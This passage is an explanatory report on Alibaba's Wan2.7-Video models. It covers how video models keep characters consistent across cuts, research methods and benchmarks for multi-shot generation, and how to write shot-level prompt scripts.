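# Multi-shot and narrative consistency in Alibaba's Wan2.7-Video

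## What Alibaba released and the problem it was meant to solve

Wan2.7-Video is a set of four AI models that generate and edit video from written instructions, pictures, video clips and sound. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, released the set in April 2026 as part of Wan, a line of video models it began in early 2025. Each request produces a clip of 2 to 15 seconds.

Short AI clips had looked convincing for some time before that, but combining them into a story was harder. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7-Video to Elevate Creators from Executors to Directors* says the new models address "critical gaps in narrative coherence and multi-shot consistency". These are two different problems, and a viewer who sees only one good-looking clip will notice neither.

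### Three shots of a woman in a red coat

A shot is a continuous stretch of video, and a cut is the instant when one shot changes to the next. A scene is a series of shots set in the same place and period of time. For example, a scene might have three shots. In the first, filmed from across the street, a woman in a red coat walks out of a railway station with a small brown suitcase. In the second, the camera is beside her as she waits at a crossing. The third is a close-up in which she looks up at a lit window and says, "He's home."

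When a film crew shoots a woman in three shots, much of the consistency comes from filming the same actor with the same coat and suitcase. A video model has to generate all of them anew for each shot, at a different distance and in different light. It might get the first shot right, then add a belt and a hood to her red coat in the second and make her ten years older in the third. Each shot would look fine alone, but played in order they would show three different women.

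Cross-shot consistency means that people, objects, places and voices stay the same from one shot to the next. Drift is a gradual or sudden change in a character, object or place that the story does not call for. If a woman takes off her coat on screen, its absence in the next shot is not drift, so anyone checking for drift needs to know the story as well as the pictures.

Narrative coherence is a separate matter because it requires events to follow an order that makes sense as a story. The model could keep the woman's face and coat unchanged and still put her under the window first and outside the station last, with nothing to suggest a flashback. Conversely, an audience can often follow the plot even if her collar changes shape.

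*Wan2.7-Video实测* (2026), a hands-on test by 302.AI, a company that resells access to AI models, gives a real example of an object rendered incorrectly. The testers supplied reference pictures, including one of a handbag, and a script for a 15-second advertisement in five three-second shots. Wan2.7-Video followed the script fairly well, and the testers liked its lighting. But it added a strap that was not part of the handbag, which they called a fatal flaw. The script may have contributed to the error, because its third shot has a woman adjust the bag's strap. The testers also kept only the first result, so the test doesn't show how often such errors occur.

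Better wording can only partly prevent this, because a description like "a woman in a red coat" fits countless women and coats. *Wan 3.0 有了自己的镜头美学* (2026), a hands-on review of a later Wan model by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, notes that the same prompt gives a different result each time. To keep a particular face, it recommends giving the model a picture of that face in the next request. A picture, video or voice recording used this way is called a reference.

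The reason lies partly in how these systems generate video. The Wan versions whose design Alibaba has published are diffusion models. In training, a diffusion model sees real videos with varying amounts of random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To generate a clip, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's prompt. DeepLearning.AI's *Mixture of Video Experts* describes how Wan2.2, an earlier version, splits this work between two specialised networks, one for the noisier stages and one for the cleaner ones. Any likeness between shots has to come from the noise removal itself, because the model doesn't first build a character and then film it. How this is done differs from model to model, and Alibaba has said little about how 2.7 works internally beyond calling its architecture novel and "end-to-end".

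Someone also has to check whether the woman under the window is the same woman who was at the station. The maker of one short film can do this by watching it. Researchers who compare many models over hundreds of clips often use an automated judge, an AI model that scores each generated video against set questions, such as whether the coat is the same in the first and third shots. This is faster and cheaper than a panel of viewers, but it adds a second source of error. If the judge misses a new belt, for example, it will score the clip too highly.

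### The release of April 3, 2026

Sources disagree about the launch date. GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud releases Wan2.7-Video video generation model* gives April 3 and names Alibaba's Tongyi laboratory as the developer. 302.AI also gives April 3. *阿里视频生成大模型Wan3.0正式上线* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, links to the newspaper's own report on the Wan2.7-Video release, with April 3 in the report's web address. Runpod, an American company that rents out graphics processors, gives April 7, and Manila Bulletin's *Alibaba launches Wan2.7-Video and Wan2.7-Image* (2026) appeared on April 9. News coverage from April 3 rules out the later dates, which probably reflect the time it took for the news to reach readers in English.

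The four models are named for what they do. Wan2.7-t2v turns text into video. Wan2.7-i2v animates a still image. Wan2.7-r2v uses references to put a given person or object in a new clip. Wan2.7-videoedit changes an existing clip according to a typed instruction; GMT8 Press mentions removing a train from the picture and turning a summer background into late autumn. Video is available in 720p and 1080p, where the number is the count of lines in the image.

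Alibaba describes the set as one system that takes in text, images, video and audio. The four models together accept all of these inputs, but not every model does. According to Alibaba Cloud's *wan2.7-t2v*, the text-to-video model accepts only text and audio. It cannot work from reference pictures, start or finish on a given image, or extend an existing clip. A film-maker who generates the woman in the red coat with t2v and likes the result must therefore use another of the four models to keep her in later shots.

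The 15-second limit matters as much as the inputs. At the pace of the handbag advertisement, one clip holds five shots. A two-minute film needs at least eight clips, each from a separate request. Consistency is therefore a problem both within clips and between them. In multi-shot generation, the model generates several shots in a clip from one request and can match them to one another as it goes. It starts each new clip from scratch, so the user has to supply again whatever must stay the same, either as a reference or as the end of the previous clip.

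The name Wan2.7 also covers more than one version. Alibaba Cloud lists versions of the text-to-video model dated April 25 and June 12, 2026, with identical descriptions, so it is unclear what changed between them. Results from a test in early April may not apply to the model that customers used in July.

### What Alibaba claimed

Alibaba's announcement makes three claims that bear directly on films of several shots. The most specific is that the system "ensures cross-video consistency for up to five distinct characters" by giving each their own voice and visual identity "across complex narratives". Alibaba does not say how many shots or separate clips the characters will stay recognisable across. According to GMT8 Press, a user can supply up to five subjects as references, each with a distinctive sound, and their features remain stable from one camera angle to another. On that reading, the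 claim covers characters the user has shown to the model, but not those described only in a prompt.

The second claim is that "a single prompt can yield a fully realized storyboard", which apparently means that one request returns finished video that the model has divided into shots by itself. A storyboard is ordinarily a series of still pictures, one or more per shot, that plans a film, but Alibaba's version includes drone dives, 360-degree orbits around a subject and paced transitions, which still pictures can't contain. The word is probably a translation of the Chinese 分镜, which 302.AI's testers use for their shot-by-shot script and which can mean either the drawn plan or the division of a film into shots.

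The third, and broadest, is that users can handle situations "from script input to image control effortlessly". Users can submit a multi-panel image, with several pictures side by side like a comic page, to control the direction of the story, the framing and the look of the characters. For the station scene, the user would draw or generate three panels and submit them with the script. Alibaba also had a still-image model that could make such panels. On April 1 it had launched Wan2.7-Image, which can take nine reference pictures and return twelve images in a batch, and it recommended the model for storyboards, among other uses (Alibaba Cloud, 2026).

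When the models continue an existing clip, the user can also specify the new clip's last frame. Alibaba says this removes the "braking" effect where the clips join.

Alibaba illustrated these claims with demonstration clips but gave no measurements of consistency. In the same announcement, it cites blind comparisons in which human viewers favoured Wan2.7-Image, but nothing comparable for the video models. Manila Bulletin and GMT8 Press both repeat the figure of five characters, but neither reports a test of it, so Alibaba's own claim is the only support for it.

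### The Wan line and the question of the weights

Anyone could check such claims about the first two generations of Wan on their own computer, because Alibaba published the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. It released four Wan2.1 models in February 2025 and an editing model, Wan2.1-VACE, that May; Alibaba Cloud later counted more than 5.4 million downloads of them. *Wan* (Team Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a technical account of the open models. Wan2.2 followed in July 2025. Both generations carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. "Open-weight" describes them better than "open-source", since the European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* entry lists the weights of Wan2.2 but no description of its training data.

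Alibaba then closed the main line, offering Wan2.5 and Wan2.6 only as paid online services. Runpod credits Wan2.6 with introducing multi-shot storytelling and generation from references. The video-tool vendor Miraflow dates it to December 2025. That month is widely repeated, though Atlas Cloud's *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026) could not trace it to an announcement by Alibaba. Either way, a Wan model could already cut from one shot to another within a clip before 2.7 arrived. By Runpod's account, 2.7 added a planning step before generation, much wider editing of finished clips, and the cast of up to five characters with their own voices.

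Vendors' websites contradict one another on whether Alibaba released the weights of Wan 2.7. Miraflow describes the Wan versions, including 2.7, as a series of advances in open-weight video. Runpod mentions posts that claim an Apache 2.0 release, and Atlas Cloud mentions a rumour that Alibaba gave in to its users and published part of the weights.

The evidence is against all of this. On August 20, 2026, Atlas Cloud checked Alibaba's official Wan accounts on Hugging Face and GitHub, the two main sites for sharing models and code. The accounts held 27 sets of model files and 6 code repositories, and the highest version number was 2.2. Runpod had also checked Hugging Face and reached the same conclusion. Their agreement carries some weight because their interests differ. Atlas Cloud sells access to the closed 2.7, while Runpod rents out processors for running downloaded models and would have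 gained business from a release.

Some of the confusion may come from other models that Alibaba kept publishing. Wan-Dancer, which generates dance from music, came out with open weights in July 2026, and Wan2.2-Animate-2, which transfers movement from a video to a character, followed in August, also with open weights. ComfyUI Wiki's *Wan Video Family* lists both beside Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 but has no entry for 2.5, 2.6 or 2.7. Both models are newer than Wan2.7-Video, but they are specialised tools and not substitutes for it. Researchers can pay Alibaba or a reseller for Wan2.7-Video clips and study those, but because the model is closed, they cannot examine it to see why a coat changed between shots.

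Alibaba makes a second video model, HappyHorse, outside the Wan line. It was near the top of public rankings the month Wan2.7-Video came out. 302.AI's testers were disappointed with Wan2.7 and ended their review by saying they looked forward to HappyHorse's release.

Wan2.7 was the newest of the Wan video models for about four months. Alibaba opened Wan3.0 to public testing on August 6, 2026, according to 第一财经's *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026), and launched it officially on August 24. It generates up to 30 seconds in one clip, twice the limit of Wan2.7, and accepts documents and slide presentations as well as text, images, audio and video. According to the same report, its sound and the accuracy of its on-screen text still had room to improve. Like Wan2.7's, its weights are closed. Doubling the clip length doesn't remove the difficulty, because at three seconds a shot, one request can now hold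 ten shots, but the two-minute film still needs four requests.

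## How a video model keeps a character the same across cuts

Within a single shot, a character stays consistent largely because little changes between frames. At 16 frames a second, the woman in the red coat moves a few centimetres from one frame to the next, so each frame is a close guide to its neighbours. A cut removes that guide because her face changes size, position, angle and lighting all at once when the camera jumps from across the street to the crossing. In the last frame before the cut, her face may have been only a few blurred pixels.

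Most current video models are diffusion transformers. They compress the video, divide it into small blocks called tokens, and remove noise from the tokens using an operation called attention. For each token, attention computes how well every other token matches it, then updates it with a weighted mix of the others. This lets a patch of red coat take its colour and texture from the coat in the previous frame.

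The weights also depend on position. *MultiShotMaster* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual way of numbering positions gives more weight to tokens that are close together in space and time. This helps within a shot but causes problems at a cut, because the first frame of the new shot is numbered as directly following a frame that may look nothing like it.

Training can make it harder for a model to keep a character the same across cuts. Team Wan and colleagues found that Wan2.1 struggled to learn image-to-video generation from clips whose first frame differed greatly from the rest, so they kept only clips where the similarity was above a threshold. This filter probably removes many clips with cuts. Without special training, a model may not cut at all. *HoloCine* (2025) reports that Wan2.2 returned one static shot when given a script for five shots.

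Researchers have tried three main ways to keep a character the same across cuts. A model can generate all the shots together, so that attention links them. An image model can make a still for each shot, and a video model can then animate the stills. Or a model can generate the shots in order and keep a memory of the earlier ones.

### Generating all the shots together

If the model processes the whole scene as one sequence, it denoises the character's coat in the shot outside the station and in the shot under the window at the same time. Attention passes information between the two shots at every step, so the model can match the coats without finishing either shot first.

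HoloCine works this way. It is the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2, trained further on 400,000 multi-shot samples from films and television series, with two changes to its attention. First, each shot's tokens connect to the overall description of the scene and to that shot's own line of the script, but not to the lines for other shots, so an instruction for a close-up doesn't affect the wide shot before it. Second, every token within a shot connects to every other token in that shot, but the only links between shots run through the tokens of each shot's first frame.

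Those few links are largely responsible for keeping a character the same across shots. When the developers removed them from a smaller version of the model, an old man's face and appearance changed drastically from shot to shot. The model scored 0.7225 for consistency between shots with the links, almost the same as with full attention (0.7231), and 0.6761 without them. That drop is small given that the man effectively became a different person, so the frames are worth checking as well as the scores.

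Wang and colleagues kept full attention between the shots and changed the frames' position numbers instead. Their system adds half a step at each cut, so if the frames of the first shot have positions 1, 2 and 3, the second shot starts at 4.5 rather than 4. The shots stay in order, and the gap marks each cut. The user can choose the number of shots and the length of each.

This route requires a lot of computation, and the published design of Wan2.1 shows how quickly the amount rises with clip length. A 720p frame is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high. Wan2.1 first shrinks the width and height by a factor of 8, then groups the result into two-by-two squares, so one token covers 16 by 16 pixels and each compressed frame has 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens. It also compresses the video in time, keeping the first frame separate and merging every four frames after it into one. An 81-frame clip therefore becomes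 1 + 80/4 = 21 compressed frames, or 75,600 tokens. A 241-frame clip becomes 61 compressed frames, or 219,600 tokens.

The longer clip has 2.9 times as many tokens. Full attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, to about 8.4 times as much. Computation in the network's other layers grows only 2.9 times. The total therefore grows by between 2.9 and 8.4 times, and attention takes up a larger share of it as clips get longer. At a million tokens, according to Team Wan and colleagues, attention can account for up to 95% of training time.

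| Length at 16 frames a second | Frames | Tokens | Attention cost | Cost of other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 81 | 75,600 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 241 | 219,600 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| 30 seconds | 481 | 435,600 | 33 | 5.8 |
| 2 minutes | 1,921 | 1,731,600 | 525 | 23 |

These figures come from applying the Wan2.1 formula to longer clips. They illustrate the scale of the problem but do not describe Wan2.7, which may compress video differently or use a form of attention that needs less compute.

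HoloCine's first-frame links are one way to reduce the number of connections between tokens. Under the same assumptions, each token in a 15-second clip with five equal shots would connect to about 62,000 others instead of 219,600. This made minute-long clips practical, but training HoloCine still required 128 Nvidia H800 processors, at a resolution of only 480 by 832 pixels. Wang and colleagues used a much smaller model, with about a billion parameters, and trained it on clips of 5 to 20 seconds with one to five shots.

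Because all the shots share one sequence, adding a shot to a clip of fixed length leaves less time for the others. The user must also supply the whole script at the start. Strong links between shots can cause errors too. In one HoloCine example, the first shot shows an empty glass and the second shows someone pouring water into it. In the third, the glass is empty again because the model matched it to the first shot instead of carrying over the change from the second. For the same reason, a woman who takes off her coat in the second shot might well be wearing it again in the third.

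### How a reference picture enters the model

Attention can also link a video to separate pictures. Team Wan built a version of Wan2.1 that keeps a face supplied by the user. It cuts the face out of the picture, places it on a black canvas the size of a video frame and adds this canvas as an extra frame before the video. A mask of ones and zeros marks that frame as given and the rest as still to be generated. As the model removes noise, attention carries information from the face to the new frames, just as it does between the new frames themselves.

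The team decided against using a face-recognition network, which reduces a face to a list of numbers, because such networks are built to tell people apart and may leave out a scar or a sticker. Reference pictures added as extra frames keep that detail and require fairly little extra computation. At 720p, each adds 3,600 tokens, so five would increase the attention computation for the 15-second clip in the table by about 17%.

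Wan2.1's image-to-video model uses a starting image as the first frame and generates what follows, so the image fixes the composition as well as the person. A reference leaves the composition open, so it works better for a character who has to appear at a new distance and in new light.

If every shot in a video can draw on every reference image, a character who belongs only in the second shot may appear in the first. Wang and colleagues prevent this with a mask that limits each shot to its own references. They can also place a character in a chosen part of the frame by giving the reference's tokens the position numbers of that area.

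### Making a still for each shot and animating it

The second route moves most of the matching from video to still images. *VideoMemory* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in three stages. First, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides a story into shots and lists the characters, objects and places in each. The system then searches a store of references for a suitable picture of each item, and has an image model make one if it finds none. Finally, the image model combines the references into a keyframe, which is a still that sets the look of the shot, and Wan2.2 animates it.

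The store can hold several pictures of one character. If the story needs Anna at 60 and the system has only a picture of her at 20, the image model uses that picture to create an older version of her. This lets the user make changes that the story calls for, which HoloCine failed to do with the glass.

Zhou and colleagues tested the store by running the system with and without it on eight-shot stories. They used an image-recognition network to score how similar the middle frame of each shot was to the middle frame of the first. With the store, the score for backgrounds rose from 0.28 to 0.72 and the score for characters from 0.51 to 0.65, but the score for objects rose only from 0.43 to 0.50. As the stories grew from four shots to twelve, the character score rose slightly, from 0.61 to 0.64, while the object score fell from 0.69 to 0.55.

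Computation grows slowly with this approach because each shot is a separate short clip. Based on the Wan2.1 figures, three 5-second clips need three times as much attention computation as one, while a single 15-second clip needs 8.4 times as much. But the system also has to run a language model and an image model, and an error in a keyframe carries over into the video.

The typical failure involves something the keyframe doesn't show. If a man walks into the shot two seconds after it starts, or the camera turns to show another wall, the video model has to generate his face or the wall without a reference, and the result will be different next time. Wang and colleagues make this criticism, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *FilmWeaver* that clips generated independently often join badly. Both groups were building rival systems, but the objection is sound. The VideoMemory scores don't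 rule out the problem, since they are based on one frame per shot.

Making keyframes first and then animating them is still competitive. In HoloCine's own comparison, a system that made its keyframes with StoryDiffusion and animated them with Wan2.2 scored 0.736 for consistency between shots, against HoloCine's 0.751, and scored slightly higher than HoloCine for visual appeal. However, in the example that *HoloCine* shows, the system's characters had visibly changed by the fourth and fifth shots. The section on joining clips discusses what a film-maker gains by supplying storyboard images to Wan2.7 itself.

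### Generating the shots in order, with a memory

In the third approach, the model generates the video a piece at a time, using what it has already made as a guide, so the length isn't fixed in advance. Team Wan's streaming version of Wan2.1 produced a 15-minute video this way, but its attention covered only a short moving window of the video. Once a character's last appearance falls outside such a window, the model has no earlier frames of that character to match. Films with cuts need a longer memory and a way to choose what to keep in it.

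Luo and colleagues use two memories. One holds the most recent frames of the current shot and keeps the movement smooth. The other holds frames from earlier shots, which the system selects by comparing them with the prompt for the new shot. At a cut, the system empties the first memory and fills the second. If the prompt mentions the woman and her suitcase, the system is likely to select frames that show both, even from several shots earlier.

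During training, the model began to copy the stored frames instead of following the prompt, and its videos lost movement. Luo and colleagues reduced the copying by adding noise to the stored frames and mixing in irrelevant ones, so that the model had to learn which frames to use. They added much less noise to the recent frames, because too much noise in those made the movement disjointed.

*CausalCine* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of frames matters. Its system extends the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 and generates video in pieces of about 12 frames. For each new piece, it uses the previous three pieces and the five older compressed frames whose content best matches what it is generating. Attention therefore covers the same amount of video however long the film becomes.

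Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 100 test prompts in which characters disappear and later return. With no long-term memory, the system scored 0.58 for consistency between shots. Keeping the opening frames as a fixed memory raised the score only to 0.61, since the opening of a film often has little to do with the current shot. Choosing frames by content instead raised it to 0.75. Of the ablations described here, this one gives the clearest evidence that the benefit of a memory depends on which frames it holds.

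CausalCine is also fast. After further training to cut noise-removal steps to four, it generates 16 frames a second on eight Nvidia H200 processors, and the user can add shots as it runs. On 15-second videos, it scored 0.661 for consistency between shots, against 0.682 for HoloCine and 0.653 for MultiShotMaster. CausalCine and HoloCine have the same lead author, so there is little reason to suspect that the comparison is unfair to HoloCine. At the length of a Wan2.7 clip, generating the shots together seems to make them slightly more consistent, without being faster.

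When a system generates shots in order, early mistakes spread to later ones. *GroundShot* (Lai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem that doesn't depend on the model's quality. In the station scene, the first shot shows the woman from across the street, where her face is too small to be much use as a reference. If the system stores that view, every later shot has to match a face that was never clear.

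GroundShot generates the shots out of order. A language model reads the script and estimates which shot will show each character, object or place most clearly, and the system makes that shot first. In the station scene, it would start with the close-up under the window. It would then extract a picture of the woman from that shot, check that her face is sharp and unobstructed, and store the picture separately from the background. The system uses that picture to generate the other shots, then puts them all back in story order.

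When two characters need opposite orders, the system gives people priority over objects and objects over places. It requires no retraining and works with existing video models, but every shot needs extra checks and sometimes repairs. Lai and colleagues report better consistency than earlier methods on a benchmark they designed themselves.

### What is known about Wan2.7

Alibaba has not said which of these methods Wan2.7-Video uses, or whether it combines them. The most technical sentence in Alibaba Cloud's announcement mentions training on "aligned video edits" and a "novel end-to-end architecture" for reconstructing content from written instructions and reference images.

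Aligned edits are presumably pairs of clips that match except for one change, such as the same landscape with and without a train. Training on such pairs would teach a model to keep everything else unchanged, which could help with consistency, but Alibaba mentions them in connection with editing, not cuts. "End-to-end" is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues use the term for systems that generate all the shots directly, without keyframes. Alibaba may mean that, or only that a single network carries out the whole edit.

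Alibaba has not disclosed the model's parameter count, type of attention, or amount of training data, or how it places cuts and takes in references. It appears to have published no technical report on either the Wan2.6 or Wan2.7 video models, so researchers who used them have had to cite marketing pages. *MSAVBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-shot video with sound, cites the 2025 technical report for the open Wan models but only the product website for Wan2.7. *AcoustiTrace* (2026) cites Alibaba's announcement, and *Complementary Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Consistent Long-Form Video Generation* (2026) relies on a similar blog post for Wan2.6.

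Miraflow says Wan 2.7 has 27 billion parameters, with 14 billion active at a time, but Alibaba has not confirmed this. The description resembles the open Wan2.2, which also divides its work between specialised networks and has "A14B" in the names of its larger models, so the figures may have been carried over from that model.

The Wan team has been more open about its other models. Hugging Face's *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026), a community article, lists technical reports from July 2026 on a music model and a streaming model. *Wan-Image* (2026), the team's report on Wan2.7-Image, is more relevant here. In that model, a language model plans the pictures and a diffusion transformer draws them. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, Wan2.7-Image processes a whole series of images in one attention context, so each picture takes its characters, lighting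 and style from the others. This is the first route applied to still images. In Alibaba's own evaluation, about 80% of the series passed.

A reasonable guess is that the video model works in a similar way, planning the shots first and then generating them together. The same team released both within days of each other, and a 15-second clip is short enough to generate jointly. But this is an inference, because a model that generated its shots in order could accept the same prompts and return the same kind of clip.

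What happens between clips is clearer, because the user does the job that a memory does in FilmWeaver or GroundShot. The person making the two-minute film chooses which picture of the woman to include in each new request. GroundShot's reasoning applies here however the model works internally, so it makes sense to generate the close-up first and use that as the reference, rather than the wide shot outside the station.

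## Writing a script that the model will cut into shots

Wan2.7-t2v has no separate control for the number of shots, so the prompt's wording determines where it cuts. A film-maker who wants particular shots writes a shot-level script, a prompt that describes the action, length and camera view of each shot.

### Asking for several shots

Alibaba Cloud's *Wan2.7-T2V API Reference* gives two ways to ask for cuts. The user can write "Generate a multi-shot video" and leave the division to the model, or give each shot a time range, as in "Shot 1 [0-3 seconds]". For one continuous take, the user writes "Generate a single-shot video". If the prompt doesn't mention shots, the model may still cut, depending on the content.

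The formula for the timed version in Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation prompt guide* opens with an overall description of the story and its mood, then gives each shot a number, a time range and its content. In Alibaba's examples, one three-shot story runs 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10 seconds, which leaves a second unassigned at each cut, while a five-shot detective story runs 0–3, 3–6, 6–9 and so on. Continuous ranges are better because they give each cut one exact time.

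To get multiple shots from Wan2.6, users must set the shot_type parameter to "multi" and turn on automatic prompt rewriting, according to *Wan 2.7*, Alibaba Cloud's user guide to the text-to-video models. Wan2.7 ignores shot_type.

Wan2.7 can cut within a clip, but that change may be one reason why vendors disagree about it. Some advertise built-in multi-shot output, and at least one says the model lacks it. The old switch is gone, and Alibaba Cloud's *Wan text-to-video API reference*, which was last updated in January 2026 and predates 2.7, still lists multi-shot narrative as "wan2.6 only". The current documentation lists the feature for both 2.6 and 2.7. *CAST-Bench* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave Wan2.7 0.894 out of 1 for producing the requested number of shots, and *MSAVBench* also tests it as a multi-shot model.

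### Settings that affect the cuts

The default duration is 5 seconds, so someone who pastes in a 15-second script and forgets this setting will get a 5-second clip.

The prompt can have up to 5,000 characters, and the system drops anything beyond that, so a script that is too long loses its ending. A separate negative prompt of up to 500 characters lists things that should not appear.

The prompt_extend setting, which is on by default, uses a language model to rewrite and expand the user's prompt before the video model receives it. Alibaba Cloud says this greatly improves results from short prompts but takes longer. Alibaba's advice on rewriting multi-shot scripts is inconsistent. Qianwen's *text to video*, from the company's Qwen platform, recommends rewriting for multi-shot videos, and the detective example leaves the setting on. The newer user guide requires rewriting only for Wan2.6,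 and the prompt guide recommends structured prompts to users who need precise control.

It makes sense to leave rewriting on for a one-line idea and turn it off for a finished script, where it could change a line of dialogue or a camera instruction. The documented response includes the original prompt but not the rewritten one, so the user can't check what changed. If a clip made without rewriting looks flat, the user can turn rewriting on and try again with the same seed (the number that sets the starting noise), though Alibaba warns that the same seed may not reproduce a clip exactly.

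The user can also supply a sound recording, and the model matches the characters' mouths to it. The recording must be a WAV or MP3 file of 2 to 30 seconds and no more than 15 MB. If it is longer than the clip, the model uses only its beginning. If it is shorter, the rest of the clip is silent. The sound starts when the clip does, so a line that belongs in the last shot needs the right length of silence or background noise before it. Without a recording, the model generates speech, sound effects and music itself.

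Alibaba charges per second of video, at a rate that depends on the resolution. The default is 1080p, so choosing 720p for drafts saves money. Failed requests are free, but a clip with a missing cut counts as a success and is charged.

### A four-shot script for 15 seconds

The station scene from the start of this report needs one more shot, to show the window before the woman speaks. A script for it could read:

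> A quiet evening drama in a rainy city, filmed realistically. The same woman appears in every shot. She is about 35, with short black hair, a plain red wool coat and a small brown suitcase. Only hard cuts. Light rain and distant traffic, no background music.
>
> Shot 1 [0–4 s] Long shot, eye level, fixed camera. The woman walks out of a railway station towards the camera, carrying the suitcase.
>
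> Shot 2 [4–7 s] Hard cut to a pedestrian crossing. Medium shot, eye level, fixed camera. She stands waiting as cars pass in front of her.
>
> Shot 3 [7–11 s] Hard cut to a narrow street of brick houses. Long shot, eye level, fixed camera. She stops outside a house with one lit window upstairs and puts the suitcase down.
>
> Shot 4 [11–15 s] Hard cut, same street. Close-up of her face, eye level, fixed camera. She looks up, pauses, then says quietly and slowly, with relief, "He's home." Her voice is low and clear, with a British accent. She says nothing else.

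The settings would be a duration of 15 seconds, 720p for the first attempts, prompt rewriting off and a fixed seed. The negative prompt would be "belt, hood", because adding either would spoil the coat. The script is about 1,000 characters long, a fifth of the limit.

The woman's description comes first because it applies to every shot. Describing her differently in each shot would give the model four slightly different women to generate. Words alone can't specify her face exactly, so a longer film would also need references.

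Many of the other choices follow results from *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026), which tested how well 14 video systems follow shot-level scripts. Wan2.6 made 97.1% of the requested cuts in scripts that changed location, but only 76.4% in scripts that stayed in one place. The first two cuts here therefore move her somewhere new. The third can't, because she has to be under the window, so it jumps from a long shot to a close-up to make the change as obvious as possible.

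The camera stays at eye level and doesn't move because the systems followed those instructions best. Across all 14 systems, eye-level shots scored 76 out of 100 and fixed cameras 74, compared with 14 for a tilted camera and 27 for one that follows the subject. Shot sizes were less reliable, with long shots scoring 66, close-ups 49 and medium shots 40, and the systems tended to frame too wide. A wider view of the crossing would do no harm. The close-up is riskier, but the audience has to see her face when she speaks.

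The last shot follows Alibaba's formula for speech, which covers the words, emotion, tone, speed, timbre and accent. The script includes "She says nothing else" because some systems in CAST-Bench filled the time after a short line with invented speech. It also specifies no music, because each clip would otherwise come with its own and the music would change abruptly where two clips join. Adding one piece of music to the finished film is easier.

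| Shot | Time | Length | Frames at 30 a second | What has to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–4 s | 4 s | 120 | Leaving the station |
| 2 | 4–7 s | 3 s | 90 | Waiting |
| 3 | 7–11 s | 4 s | 120 | Stopping, putting down the suitcase |
| 4 | 11–15 s | 4 s | 120 | Looking up, a pause, two words |
| *Each of nine shots in 10 seconds* | | 1.1 s | 33 | One gesture or about three words |

The crossing gets the least time because almost nothing happens there. The average is 3.75 seconds a shot.

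The most crowded requests in CAST-Bench are for nine shots in ten seconds. Each shot lasts 1.1 seconds, so the woman could look up or speak but hardly do both. Small errors also matter more, because a cut that comes half a second late takes 45% of a 1.1-second shot, compared with 13% of an average shot in the station script. A model could therefore fail at these requests and still handle four shots in fifteen seconds well.

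### What MSBench tests

Huang and colleagues wrote 300 scripts containing 822 shots and 522 transitions, the joins between one shot and the next. Half of the 250 main scripts are for 4-second videos and half are for 8-second ones, with two to four shots each. The other 50 are for 15-second videos with four to six shots. Every script specifies the time, content and camera for each shot, and whether the shots meet in a hard cut, a dissolve, a fade or a wipe. The 14 systems produced 3,950 videos.

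The benchmark has eleven measures in four groups:

- **Picture:** appearance and technical quality.
- **Motion:** how much movement there is and whether it is physically believable.
- **Following the script:** events, transitions, cut timing and camera.
- **Consistency across shots:** characters and objects, backgrounds, and faces.

The overall score is the average of the four group scores. A system's appearance score barely predicted its overall score, with a correlation of only 0.08.

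To check the scores, three people compared 540 pairs of videos without knowing which systems had made them. The ranking from their choices had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark's ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The overall score matched people's choices less closely for single videos, picking the one they preferred 67% of the time, while one person's choice matched another's 77% of the time.

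Five people also rated 780 videos on the separate measures. Their ratings correlated strongly with the automatic scores for transitions (0.90) and cut timing (0.82), but less so for faces (0.63), characters and objects (0.46), and backgrounds (0.39). The benchmark is therefore better at detecting a missing cut than a change in a character's clothing.

The automated judge was Qwen3.8, an Alibaba model, so it might have favoured Wan. When the researchers repeated the scoring with a model from ByteDance, which makes the rival video model Seedance, the ranking hardly changed.

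### How a script goes wrong

**Missing cuts.** Two shots merge into one. In the station script, this would most likely happen at the third cut, where the camera might drift towards the woman's face instead of jumping to it. Scripts that stay in one place are more likely to have this problem. Huang and colleagues tested this by moving the second shot of 24 such scripts to a new location and running both versions through three systems. The number of clips with a change of shot rose from 21 to 50 out of 72. For Wan2.6 alone, it rose from 13 to 18 out of 24, which could be due to chance.

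The model may add **extra cuts** by splitting one scripted shot, perhaps showing the station doors and then the woman's feet. Among the seven general-purpose systems built to generate several shots, the share of videos with too many shots rose from 8% for two-shot scripts to 24% for four-shot ones.

**Late or early cuts.** The shots are all there, but one runs into the time of the next, and an action or a line may lose its end. MSBench adds up the errors at the start and end of every shot, E, divides by the length of the video, T, and computes

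score = e^(−E/T)

Suppose the second cut in the station script comes at 8 seconds instead of 7. Shot 2 ends and shot 3 starts a second late, so E is 2 and the score is e^(−2/15), or 0.88. If instead the third cut is missing, shot 3 ends 4 seconds late, and the formula counts the 4 seconds of the lost shot twice, so E is 12 and the score falls to 0.45. The steep drop is reasonable because a film-maker can often trim a late cut but can't recover a close-up that the model never made.

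**Requested dissolves often become hard cuts.** In a dissolve, one picture fades into the next. Across all systems, 46% of requested dissolves came out as hard cuts and only 28% as dissolves. The error is easy to miss in a draft because the shots themselves may be right. It is the easiest failure to fix, since any editing program can dissolve between two shots.

**Events in the wrong shot.** The woman might put down her suitcase at the crossing and arrive at the house without it. MSBench checks for each event in both the intended shot and the whole video, so an event in the wrong shot gets half marks. It would get full marks if only the whole video were checked.

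The model tends to replace an unusual view with a common one. When a script specified a view from directly overhead, 64% of the shots showed an ordinary high angle instead. Requests for the camera to pan, travel or follow someone produced a fixed camera 25% to 29% of the time.

### Wan2.6 beside two competitors

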